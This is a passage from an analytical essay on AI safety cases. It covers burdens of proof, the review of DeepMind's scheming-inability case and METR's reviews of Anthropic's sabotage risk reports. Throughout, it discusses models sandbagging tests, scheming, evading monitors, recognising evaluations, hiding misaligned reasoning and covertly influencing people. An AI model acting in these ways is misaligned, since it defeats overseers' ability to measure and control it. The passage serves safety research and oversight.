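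The proposer starts by entering a case in GSN. Everything in it goes into a commitment store, a list of what the proposer currently stands by, and only the proposer can add to the list or remove anything from it. The reviewer then takes a turn, and a separate record keeps every exchange. These are her main moves:

| Reviewer's move | Meaning | Replies open to the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-argument | "I argue that Q", against a claim P | Withdraw P, or defend it with a claim or justification |
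| Resolution demand | P and Q conflict | Withdraw one, or justify holding both |
| Challenge | "Why P?" | Give a justification or another claim, or withdraw P |
| Question | "Is it the case that P?" | Claim P, claim the opposite, or withdraw P |
| Query | "Please clarify" | Add a claim, context or assumption |

The reviewer can also leave a comment, an option the designers added after testers asked for it. By the end of each turn, the proposer must have replied to every item, and every line of argument must still end in evidence. The rounds continue until the reviewer accepts or rejects the case, the proposer withdraws it, or they reach any limit the participants have agreed on.

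In the case for M, D3 would be a counter-argument to C2. The game allows counter-arguments only against claims, and D1 concerns the link between E1 and C1, so the reviewer would have to enter D1 as a challenge to that link. If the team lowered the threshold in C1 and C2 to 5% to satisfy D3 but kept the 7.7% bound from R2, the reviewer could demand that the team resolve the conflict.

The company also assumes that M's 60 attempts were independent. She can't challenge an assumption, but she can question it. If she does, the team must withdraw it or turn it into a claim, which needs evidence and can be challenged in the next round. The effect is much the same as in Carneades.

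In the game, the proposer must reply to every item, even an unsupported "Why?", but the reply doesn't have to be good. Any permitted reply removes the mark beside the challenged claim from the diagram, so if the reply is poor, the reviewer has to notice and object again. The full exchange remains in the record, but a decision-maker who looks only at the diagram will see no open questions.

The published tests don't show whether the game improves reviews, because nobody compared the faults reviewers found with and without it. For the latest version, two safety engineers each spent about an hour on set tasks, and two experts in software usability gave the program an average of 4.3 out of 5. Users wanted a warning when a withdrawal affects other parts of the case. If the team withdrew C2, C0 would lose a claim it depends on, and the software would display no warning.

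### Who must show that the model tried

A test result shows what a model can do only if the model was not sandbagging (failing on purpose). Either the company has to show that the model was not sandbagging, or the reviewer has to show that it was.

Even a small chance of sandbagging greatly weakens the evidence from failed attempts. If M would succeed on 2% of attempts when C1 is true and 15% when it is false, a run of 60 failures on good software is about 5,100 times as likely if C1 is true. If there is also a 5% chance that a capable M would deliberately fail every time, the same run is only about six times as likely if C1 is true. Adding attempts can't solve the problem, because that 5% chance keeps the likelihood ratio from ever exceeding 20.

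Carneades gives one reason to put the burden on the reviewer and another to put it on the company. As with an expert's unreliability, one instance of sandbagging is easier to show than its complete absence, which suggests that the reviewer should have to find one. But Gordon and colleagues also assign the burden to whoever has better access to the evidence. The company has the logs and can run M again under different conditions, while an outside reviewer may have only a written report.

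The argument from access seems stronger here. An expert witness normally has a reputation and a record that the other side can examine, but a new model has neither. If the reviewer had to show sandbagging without access to M, the company could win the point by refusing access. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the developer also has to show that the model did not sandbag, as part of showing that the evaluators drew out enough of its ability.

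The company can fairly object that it could never finish proving that M did its best. A model that can hide its ability in one test might hide it in the next, so a determined reviewer could dismiss every result. The murder rule offers a way to divide the work. The company would first present results from checks such as training M directly on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps, and searching its written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test. The reviewer would then need a specific sign of sandbagging, such as M failing tasks that an older, weaker version could solve. If she found one, the company would have to persuade the decision-maker that M did its best. As with D1, she should also say which further check would satisfy her.

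This division works only if the reviewer can examine the checks. It also leaves the burden of persuasion on the company, so C1 is not accepted if the evidence is evenly balanced. That seems right, because wrongly accepting C1 could let M attack somebody's network, which is worse than delaying a product by wrongly rejecting it.

### When the claim is vague

If the company had never defined "serious" in C0, the reviewer could not have found a counterexample, because the team could have dismissed any attack she showed M carrying out as not serious. The vague term would have protected the claim from objections, which is a good reason to count vagueness against the author.

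The missing definition may have to come from the public or from whoever wrote the safety case. How much harm society should tolerate is a public question. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes the International AI Safety Report on developers showing that a product doesn't exceed maximum risk thresholds "set by the regulator". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise has governments decide how severe various impacts are and developers demonstrate safety. The writer of a particular document, however, has to explain what it covers. Google DeepMind published a safety case that did not define "severe harm", and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) held that the company should say what scale of harm it meant, as long as society had reached no consensus.

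Courts often read an unclear term in a contract against the party that wrote it, and a reviewer could do the same. She would take "serious" in its widest reasonable sense, perhaps including an attack that shuts down a shop's website for an hour. The company could then defend C0 in that sense or define the term more narrowly. In the dialogue game, "Please clarify" would oblige it to choose. The missing definition is a reason to reject the case as written, but it is not evidence that M is dangerous, so a good definition should remove the objection completely.

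### How much support an objection needs

Yuan and colleagues require a reply to every objection, while Gohar and colleagues want each objection to include a clear rationale, to "prevent frivolous challenges". They also want the objector to record how severe and how likely the problem is, partly to stop people from gaming the process with trivial objections.

These positions are compatible if the support required depends on what the objection is about. A reviewer should need no evidence to ask about anything the company had to establish anyway, such as whether M had tools T during the test. An objection that something unusual went wrong, for example that a tester altered the results, should need at least a scintilla of evidence. Otherwise the company would have to prove that everyone who handled the data was honest. D1 and D3 would both pass, since the reviewer has logs for one and test scores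 for the other, but the objection "unless it does not work" would fail.

The rule has to account for secrecy. If the only evidence of altered results would be in files that the company refuses to release, a reviewer who must provide evidence cannot raise the objection. The company should then have to either release the files to someone the reviewer trusts or accept the burden of proof itself.

### Unsafe until shown safe

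*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the governance of frontier models "must place the responsibility of demonstrating safety cases on developers". According to the paper, this should encourage rigorous testing and competition between developers to make the most convincing case, but in practice the responsibility will probably continue to fall on the businesses that build products with the models. Those businesses would be poorly placed to provide evidence about training. If the company in the example had bought M from somebody else, it could test M but might have no record of how the developer trained it.

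The usual argument for the rule "unsafe until shown safe" is that the opposite rule rewards ignorance, since a developer that tests nothing will find no problems and its system will count as safe. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) connects the burden of proof with the argument from ignorance, the fallacy of treating a statement as true because nobody has proved it false. A failure to prove M safe doesn't make it unsafe, so the rule would commit the same fallacy if it were read as a claim that M is unsafe. Under Prakken and Sartor's definition of persuasion, a judge who finds that a party has not met its burden is not convinced that the statement is true, but need not believe that it is false. The rule is therefore best understood as governing what people may do with M while they don't know whether it is safe.

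A reviewer can always think of another doubt, so a company could answer objections for years without being allowed to use a harmless model. One partial remedy for this serious problem is to end the burden of production once a party has produced enough evidence on a point. After that, a further objection creates only a tactical burden, and only if the other side supports it with a good argument. The standard of proof can also be lower than certainty.

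A fixed number of rounds would end the dispute too, but its effect depends on who has the burden of persuasion. If M counts as safe by default, the company can give weak replies until the last round and then deploy M. If M counts as unsafe by default, the company gains nothing from delay, but a hostile reviewer might. A decision-maker who can dismiss objections as well as claims would then help.

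Another proposal is to have someone argue in full that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues report that an influential paper on AI suggested reviewing such "risk cases" alongside safety cases. They object that engineers originally designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the method. Adding a second document also wouldn't settle who has the burden of proof, because a decision-maker who finds the two cases equally convincing still needs a rule for what to do.

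The rule also needs a standard of proof, and AI differs from older industries in this respect. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about frontier AI. In established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses any risk. Without agreed criteria, the company and a reviewer can both accept that M should be treated as unsafe until shown safe and still disagree about whether the company has shown it. The company should at least fix its own standard before the tests, because afterwards it could choose one it knows M meets.

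### What the law asks developers to show

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places a burden of proof, in the strict sense, on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer can try to rebut this with "sufficiently substantiated" arguments about that particular model. This is a standard of proof, though a vague one, and it applies only to whether the model falls under the stricter rules for models with systemic risk.

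Those rules require the developer to evaluate the model and assess and reduce its systemic risks. A developer can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice. Otherwise, it must demonstrate that its own methods are adequate. Developers that sign the voluntary code published in July 2025 must write a report justifying why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. This is close to a duty to write a safety case, but each developer defines its own criteria for acceptable risk.

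California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and must disclose how involved outside evaluators were. They do not have to hire outside evaluators or prove that a model is safe enough to release. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state would have to show that the developer's statement was false.

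New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The original wording limited the risk a developer could take but set no standard of proof for showing that a model was within that limit.

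## An outside review of one published case, step by step

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. Stephen Barrett and six co-authors reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026. They numbered their objections and marked those DeepMind had already raised, so readers can see which ones were new.

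### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind presented its case as a diagram. The top three claims are roughly these:

- C1: Model X, in deployment Y, could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.
- C1.1: To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
- C1.2: The model lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is the ability to act against the developer's wishes without anyone noticing. "Top human-level" means as well as the most skilled people. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge and look for more.

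DeepMind supported the need for stealth by comparing a model to an employee. It said ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company they work for. A model under similar oversight would therefore have to be as stealthy as those people to do the same. DeepMind cited a consensus among experts to support the need for situational awareness.

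The evidence for C1.2 comes from five proxy tasks for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), an agent running an experimental version of the model solved two of each kind. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections.

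C1 follows from C1.1 and C1.2, because a model that lacks either capability lacks something it needs. DeepMind also doesn't have to show that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder. The reviewers praised the clear structure and the decision to release the tests, and called the case unusually explicit about its weaknesses.

### Four person-months of work

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. Between them they had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, which one of the authors, Robin Bloomfield, helped to create. His involvement is a reason for some caution about the paper's account of how well it worked.

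They had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong explained what the top-level claim was meant to say before the project began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers did the rest from published documents, in this order:

1. Each member read the case alone and wrote down any doubts.
2. The team examined the scope of the case, its purpose and the decision it was supposed to support.
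3. Two members took one branch of the argument each, looked for objections to every element, and then criticised each other's work.
4. The team modelled the system and worked out how it might cause harm.
5. Members checked the theory behind the argument and weighed the test results.
6. The team wrote three counter-cases.

Some of these steps overlapped. The members read separately at first so that they wouldn't influence each other. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the authors' bias towards their own case. They took this approach from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

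The team spent much of its effort supplying what the case lacked. For example, it drew its own model of the system, with eleven components including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model. The team says that if it had been in close contact with DeepMind, it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work.

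### Twenty numbered objections

Each objection's label combines the number of the claim it challenges with a serial number. D1.2.1.1-2, for example, is the second objection to C1.2.1.1, the claim that the stealth tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming. The objection is that Google DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, whereas in use the model's tools and supporting software could make it stealthier. The phrase "Already noted by GDM" marks an objection that Google DeepMind had listed in its own paper.

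The appendix to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* contains 20 objections, and DeepMind had already noted ten of them. They are distributed as follows:

| Part of the argument | Already noted by DeepMind | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top-level claim (C1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm needs both capabilities (C1.1) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Why harm needs top human-level stealth (under C1.1.1) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
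| Harm needs basic situational awareness (C1.1.2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The model lacks the stealth (under C1.2.1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The model lacks the awareness (C1.2.2 and below) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

DeepMind had already identified most of the doubts about oversight and its tests. For example, it noted that a model might act too fast for anyone to stop it, that people might oversee AI less closely than they oversee staff, and that its human comparison scores were few and noisy. It had listed none of the objections to the top-level claim, to the idea that harm needs both capabilities, or to the need for situational awareness. This is one case with few objections, but it fits the usual argument for outside review, that authors question their evidence more readily than how they framed the problem.

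For 12 of the 20 objections, the reviewers suggest a repair, such as broadening a set of tests or narrowing a claim. They say the other eight are self-explanatory or covered by a suggestion elsewhere. That seems optimistic for the two about sandbagging, because a developer would want to know which checks would satisfy the reviewers. Another of the eight, D1.2.2-2, is that the pass rate DeepMind used as a threshold for situational awareness may be too low. This objection is hard to interpret, because a low threshold is normally the cautious choice, making it harder to declare a model incapable.

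The numbering also has two gaps. The list includes D1.1.2-2 but not D1.1.2-1, and D1.2.2-2 but not D1.2.2-1. The reviewers may have merged or withdrawn the missing objections, but the list includes no explanation.

Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, DeepMind's own ten objections were enough to leave C1 unsupported. DeepMind had called these objections important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind considered the objections acceptable residual doubts, and criticized it for not estimating the risks or explaining why they were acceptable. They did not assess overall confidence in C1, because that makes little sense while the argument has unanswered objections.

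This is a correct use of the method, but it makes a developer that keeps quiet about its doubts look better at first than one that publishes ten of them. The reviewers recognised that criticising published cases could also discourage developers from publishing any, and said they had tried to be constructive for that reason.

### A top-level claim wider than the argument

D1-1, the only objection to C1 itself, is that the claim is broader than the argument for it. DeepMind's argument covers only harm through scheming, and only by a model that the company uses internally. C1 includes neither restriction, so a reader could take it to cover accidents or misuse. C1 is also worded more strongly than the paper's abstract. In C1 the model "could not" cause severe harm, while in the abstract it is "almost certainly incapable" of doing so.

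The claim's terms are vague too. The case doesn't define "severe harm". DeepMind explained the term only in another paper, as incidents that significantly harm humanity. It excluded ordinary car crashes and left the exact threshold to society. To proceed, the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They based it on New York's AI legislation and a British government scale of harm.

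"Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. The reviewers wanted to know which, because the possible harm determines how strong a safety case has to be. DeepMind had published no analysis of severity, exposure or how easily people could control the harm. The reviewers considered all three and concluded that the case needed the most rigorous kind of safety engineering.

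DeepMind also extended the claim to the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers pointed out that developers deliberately improve many of the relevant abilities, such as planning and understanding other people's beliefs, because they make a model more useful, though they may also make it more deceptive. They wanted the case to state which observed behaviour would invalidate it, and not to rely on a date alone.

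C1 was apparently broad on purpose. Elsewhere in the review, the team says it understood DeepMind to be assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned or scheming. D1-1 doesn't mention this, so someone who reads only the numbered list will probably think the wording was careless. The explanation also changes the kind of argument DeepMind is making, because if human oversight prevents the harm, the case is partly about control and not only about the model's inability.

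DeepMind could answer D1-1 by limiting C1 to scheming. This would also remove part of D1.1-2, which says that a model could cause harm openly if the people around it approved, since a model that hides nothing is not scheming. But most of the other objections would remain, because they concern whether scheming requires these capabilities and whether the tests show that the model lacks them.

### Whether harm needs both capabilities

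In objection D1.1-1, the reviewers argue that a stealthy model with no situational awareness of its own could still cause severe harm, because the information it needs might be in its instructions. In D1.1-2, they argue that a model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. If both objections are right, either capability may be enough for harm, and DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both, a change the reviewers recommend.

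The case would be much harder to prove if it had to show that the model lacks both the stealth and the awareness, rather than at least one of them. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the model lacks the stealth and 80% sure that it lacks the awareness, and that these two judgements are independent. The probability that it lacks at least one is 98%, but the probability that it lacks both is only 72%.

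Even the 98% is too high, because the model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on both sets of tests. DeepMind listed sandbagging separately as a weakness of the stealth tests and of the awareness tests. If there is a 5% chance that the model has both capabilities and hid them, confidence that it lacks at least one cannot exceed 95%, however poorly it performs. The two branches therefore strengthen the argument less than the diagram suggests.

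The team's own analysis of how harm might occur goes further than D1.1-1 and D1.1-2 and covers four general routes. In two, safeguards weaken before any harm happens, either because a misaligned model undermines them or because staff rely on AI so much that they no longer understand their own systems. In the other two, a model causes harm directly, either by acting on its own aims or because an employee mistakenly gave it too much access. The reviewers judged that the routes starting from overreliance or a mistake require neither stealth nor situational awareness. If so, showing that the model lacks both would not establish C1 as worded, and DeepMind would still have to narrow the claim or argue separately about human error.

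The comparison with employees is supported by the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to this claim and offered two main ones, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

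The CrowdStrike incident meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, but the Knight Capital incident does not, because its losses were under $1 billion. DeepMind could reply that its claim concerns people who intend harm, and that both incidents were accidents. But a check that misses a damaging update would probably also miss it if somebody had written it on purpose. As worded, the claim is that people cannot cause severe harm, so one clear exception refutes it.

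This rebutting objection is not among the 20. The numbered objection to the same part of the argument, D1.1.1.2-1, is only that DeepMind assumed oversight would work and gave no evidence for it. Someone who read only the list would learn that the claim lacks support, but not that the reviewers thought they had found a counterexample.

On situational awareness, the reviewers read the two works that DeepMind cited as showing expert consensus. One, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, supports the idea that deliberate scheming needs some awareness but doesn't establish how much. The other, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also describes alignment failures that need no such awareness. The reviewers concluded that neither work establishes "basic" awareness as the minimum. This gap matters only if harm is possible with less than basic awareness, because if harm needs more, a model that lacks basic awareness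 is still safe.

### What the test results support

Two members judged how strongly the test results supported each claim, using the idea behind confirmation measures. They used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and published no numbers. The probabilities would have been too subjective, they said, and the tests overlapped too much to treat as independent. Their judgements were:

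| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than people on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

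The evidence supports claims about the tests better than it supports claims about what the model could do in real use, and C1 depends on claims about real use.

In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model has to notice that it can't complete a task unless it changes a configuration file. Of the other two, one involves repairing a broken tool and one involves finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. The 60 attempts in the case for model M raised the same doubt.

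This also makes the score of two out of eleven hard to interpret. The model may have solved the tool and log tasks, succeeding at two of the three kinds of test, or it may have solved two of the configuration tasks, succeeding at one kind only some of the time.

A model could also know exactly where it is running and still fail the tests because it gives up too soon or uses its tools badly. Most of the tests took place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that a model builds over several sessions through its memory.

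The reviewers found two of the stealth tests informative. In one, the model had to cover up what it had done, and in the other, it had to get past a monitor. They thought a third test, on long-term rule-breaking, was less informative because a model could fail it through poor planning. The remaining two had more to do with persuasion or weak oversight than with stealth. The reviewers were not quite consistent about these two, treating the results as nearly neutral when weighing the evidence but as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in a counter-case.

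### Three counter-cases

The reviewers turned their strongest criticisms into three counter-cases. None of them argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm.

The first objection is that DeepMind relied too heavily on its tests. It has six parts, and the reviewers say any one of them, if strong, would be enough to support the objection. Three concern this case: DeepMind did nothing to rule out sandbagging, the awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests provided less evidence than their number suggested. The other three apply to almost any case that relies on behavioural tests. For example, such tests can't distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but doesn't act on it. Developers also need to argue why tests alone are sufficient evidence, and DeepMind didn't.

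The last part is about the limits of what testing can show. The reviewers say that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. To get a 95% upper bound that low from testing alone, a team would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. By that standard, tests alone could not clear any model, however weak. The point is important for high-stakes decisions, but it does little to show whether DeepMind's case is better or worse than another developer's. The criticism of the nine similar tests is more useful to DeepMind because the company could act on it.

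The second counter-case concerns human oversight. The reviewers argue that DeepMind never said who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. AI systems are also harder to oversee than employees because they work faster and produce more than people can check, and many copies can share the same fault. People who check automated work tend to trust it too much or get tired of alerts. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models influenced people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

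The third is that DeepMind assured only the product. The case contains test results for a model, but nothing about how the company controls changes to it, protects the testing software from interference, makes decisions about safety or trains its staff. For example, a new version of the model might behave differently from the one tested. Omissions like these are a good reason to write a counter-case. DeepMind had acknowledged that commercial pressure could weaken oversight, but it didn't say how it would prevent this.

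The reviewers drew detailed diagrams for two of the counter-cases but left them out to keep the paper short. Readers therefore cannot trace each step of these counter-cases as easily as in DeepMind's case, although the reviewers tell developers to publish their arguments in structured form.

### How the reviewers judged their own methods

The two members who weighed the evidence said that the exercise had made them examine it from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend it to other reviewers who have time. Their verdict on one of the main techniques in Assurance 2.0 is unenthusiastic, even though the team had good reason to want it to work.

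At the end of the project, the team reread the doubts its members had written down during their first reading and saw that many of the later findings were already there. Members with more experience in AI, testing and safety engineering had spotted more of them.

The comparison also turned up four significant points that the structured work had not developed:

- The case considers whether the model can scheme, but not how likely it is to do so.
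- It treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- The case mixes an argument from inability with an argument from control.

The team lost some findings from the first reading during the structured review and recovered them only because it had kept the early notes.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* credits the structured method with revealing important concerns. The method may deserve that credit, since it produced the labels, the check of every step and the analysis of how harm might occur. The project shows that six outsiders can find serious problems in a published case with limited time and access. But the reviewers had studied Assurance 2.0 before the first reading, and no second team reviewed the same case without it, so the project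 can't show how many of those problems an experienced group would have missed without the method.

### A research paper or the basis for a decision

DeepMind may never have intended the case to justify a decision, which would be a reasonable defence. The reviewers could not tell whether it had. A version of the model card cites the case, which suggests that it played some part. But DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The case is also about internal use, whereas the release decisions Google describes belonged to an internal council that looked at a wider set of safety tests.

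The dates don't settle the matter either. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* on 17 April 2025 that Google had published a safety document for the model weeks after releasing it. The safety case appeared in May, but DeepMind could have completed the analysis earlier.

The reviewers judged the paper by the standard for a case that supports a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant only to demonstrate a method, it is unfair to fault the paper for lacking a list of hazards, numerical risk targets or an account of the company's safety culture. The objections to the argument hold regardless of the paper's purpose, because the nine tests are similar to one another and the CrowdStrike update contradicts a claim about what people cannot do.

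Many of the team's recommendations would prevent this uncertainty. A developer should state which decision the case supports, which version of the model it covers, which parts are weakest and what evidence would overturn it. If some evidence is confidential, the developer should say that it exists and show it to trusted reviewers. The team also wants the organisation to be the author of the case, because it takes responsibility for the decision and people find it uncomfortable to criticise named colleagues or to be criticised. Its main advice to reviewers is to assess the risks and the weakest points themselves before reading the developer's assessment.

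The reviewers also recommend several rounds of objection and reply, but their own project had only one. The project took four person-months, and the review appeared about eleven months after the case, long after the four months for which DeepMind had vouched for the model's successors. The reviewers acknowledge that developers would want a faster review and leave open whether one is possible.

The International Conference on Machine Learning has since listed *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in its 2026 programme. DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. The review mentions that the company was able to comment on the draft, but not whether it did or whether any objection changed as a result.

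## What changed between drafts in METR's reviews of Anthropic

The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case worked from a finished paper, but METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports while Anthropic was still revising them. Anthropic could therefore answer an objection before anyone else saw it. This can improve a report, but some objections then disappear before publication.

Anthropic (2025) described the first of these reports as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and released it with two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR. The report concerned sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk of this from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It examined nine ways in which sabotage could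 happen, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research or corrupting the training data of its successors. It also made three general claims about Opus 4:

- it is unreliable at highly complex tasks;
- it cannot reliably hide its reasoning when it takes on complex tasks;
- it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

### How METR graded the pilot report

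METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates 16 claims. For each one, METR judged the analytical rigour (whether the reasoning supports the claim) and the adequacy of the information (whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly, and whether it could easily have settled an ambiguity by sharing more). METR also stated whether it agreed with the claim, given the evidence "in this report or from other sources", so it could agree because of evidence that Anthropic never cited.

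METR graded each issue by its effect on the report's key conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim or part of one, but METR does not think it affects the conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the conclusion.

METR found no critical issues in the pilot report. It agreed with 14 of the claims and mostly agreed with the other two, which were that Opus 4 cannot hide its reasoning and that it is unlikely to have dangerous goals. It listed three significant issues:

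- Opus 4 might have misaligned goals without putting them into words, so the absence of such goals from its written reasoning is weaker evidence than Anthropic thought.
- Opus 4 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behaved better in them than it otherwise would.
- Anthropic had not explained how it decided how complex an act of sabotage would have to be, mainly for sabotage of safety research and training data. A reader couldn't tell whether Opus 4 was capable of it.

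The first two are undercutting objections, because METR did not claim that Opus 4 had dangerous goals. It thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. The minor issues were narrower. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into ignoring its rules as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought the two were largely unrelated.

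### From 23 issues to 12

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR gives these figures in a footnote, where it adds that some of the published issues were new and that Anthropic had also dealt with some points METR raised in conversation or other messages.

It is tempting to subtract 12 from 23 and conclude that Anthropic resolved 11 issues. But if n of the published issues were new, only 12 − n came from the earlier draft, and the number that disappeared is

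23 − (12 − n) = 11 + n.

At least one issue was new, so at least 12 disappeared. If five were new, 16 disappeared. Both counts assume that METR didn't merge or split any issues.

The figures for each grade are harder to interpret. At least three of the six issues originally graded significant no longer have that grade in the published version, but METR may have downgraded them to minor. The count may never have included the points that METR raised in conversation.

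METR reports that Anthropic's published report "addresses many" of the earlier issues, so Anthropic's revisions must account for much of the change. That doesn't show how Anthropic addressed any particular issue. It may have added evidence, weakened a claim or explained something METR had misunderstood, and these affect an argument very differently. In the case for model M, the company answered D1 by running its tests again, and one way to deal with D3 was to limit C0 to attacks that M can complete within a day. If a reviewer reported only that the number of objections had fallen, a reader could not tell whether the company had improved its evidence or claimed less.

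METR's appendix on the review process lets readers trace a few changes. The most important began when METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to keep misaligned thoughts out of it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Comparing the number of issues in the two drafts would not show that METR's question led to this finding.

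METR also recommended a public summary of redacted information about how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between its models. In response, the final report added that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms. METR could not verify the estimate directly.

### The unpublished checklist and the redactions

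Near the start of the review, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. Among the assumptions were that:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability;
- nobody had observed the model deliberately doing badly on tests at any stage of training;
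- Anthropic had not withheld anything that researchers would consider essential to judging the model's dangerous capabilities.

A checklist like this requires the developer to provide information on points that a reviewer would otherwise have to assume. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. It confirmed that Anthropic completed the checklist, but Anthropic may not have confirmed every assumption.

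Readers can partly infer one answer from the rest of the review. The checklist includes the assumption that training never directly penalised the model for written reasoning about misbehaviour. Elsewhere, METR cites Anthropic's private answers as showing that training had pressured the model "to a limited extent" to hide such reasoning. Anthropic therefore probably could not confirm the assumption without qualification.

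METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether the answers matched what employees believed. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was not substantially different, and one interview is very limited support for ten assumptions. METR had other sources, including Anthropic's internal review and permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. When METR asked about whistleblowing, Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks.

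Anthropic asked METR to comment on its redactions as well. METR used four criteria:

- scope: what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much;
- justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly;
- balance: whether the redactions weighed Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency;
- materiality: whether anything removed mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

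METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. Materiality is the most useful of the four to someone who has only the public version, because a short redaction can remove the one fact on which a conclusion depends. METR thought only the compute estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were material to its assessment, and it agreed that Anthropic should withhold them.

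The review took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October 2025. Anthropic checked the text for confidential information before publication and made no changes.

### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had four general claims and eight pathways. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version of 11 February 2026. Anthropic revised the report after reading a draft of that review, and METR's updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revision of 3 March. METR published both reviews, with a list of the issues it had removed. Counting the issues in each document gives these totals:

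| | 11 February version | 3 March version |
|---|---|---|
| Significant issues | 8 | 6 |
| Minor issues | 15 | 9 |
| Issues resolved by private correspondence | 3 | 2 |

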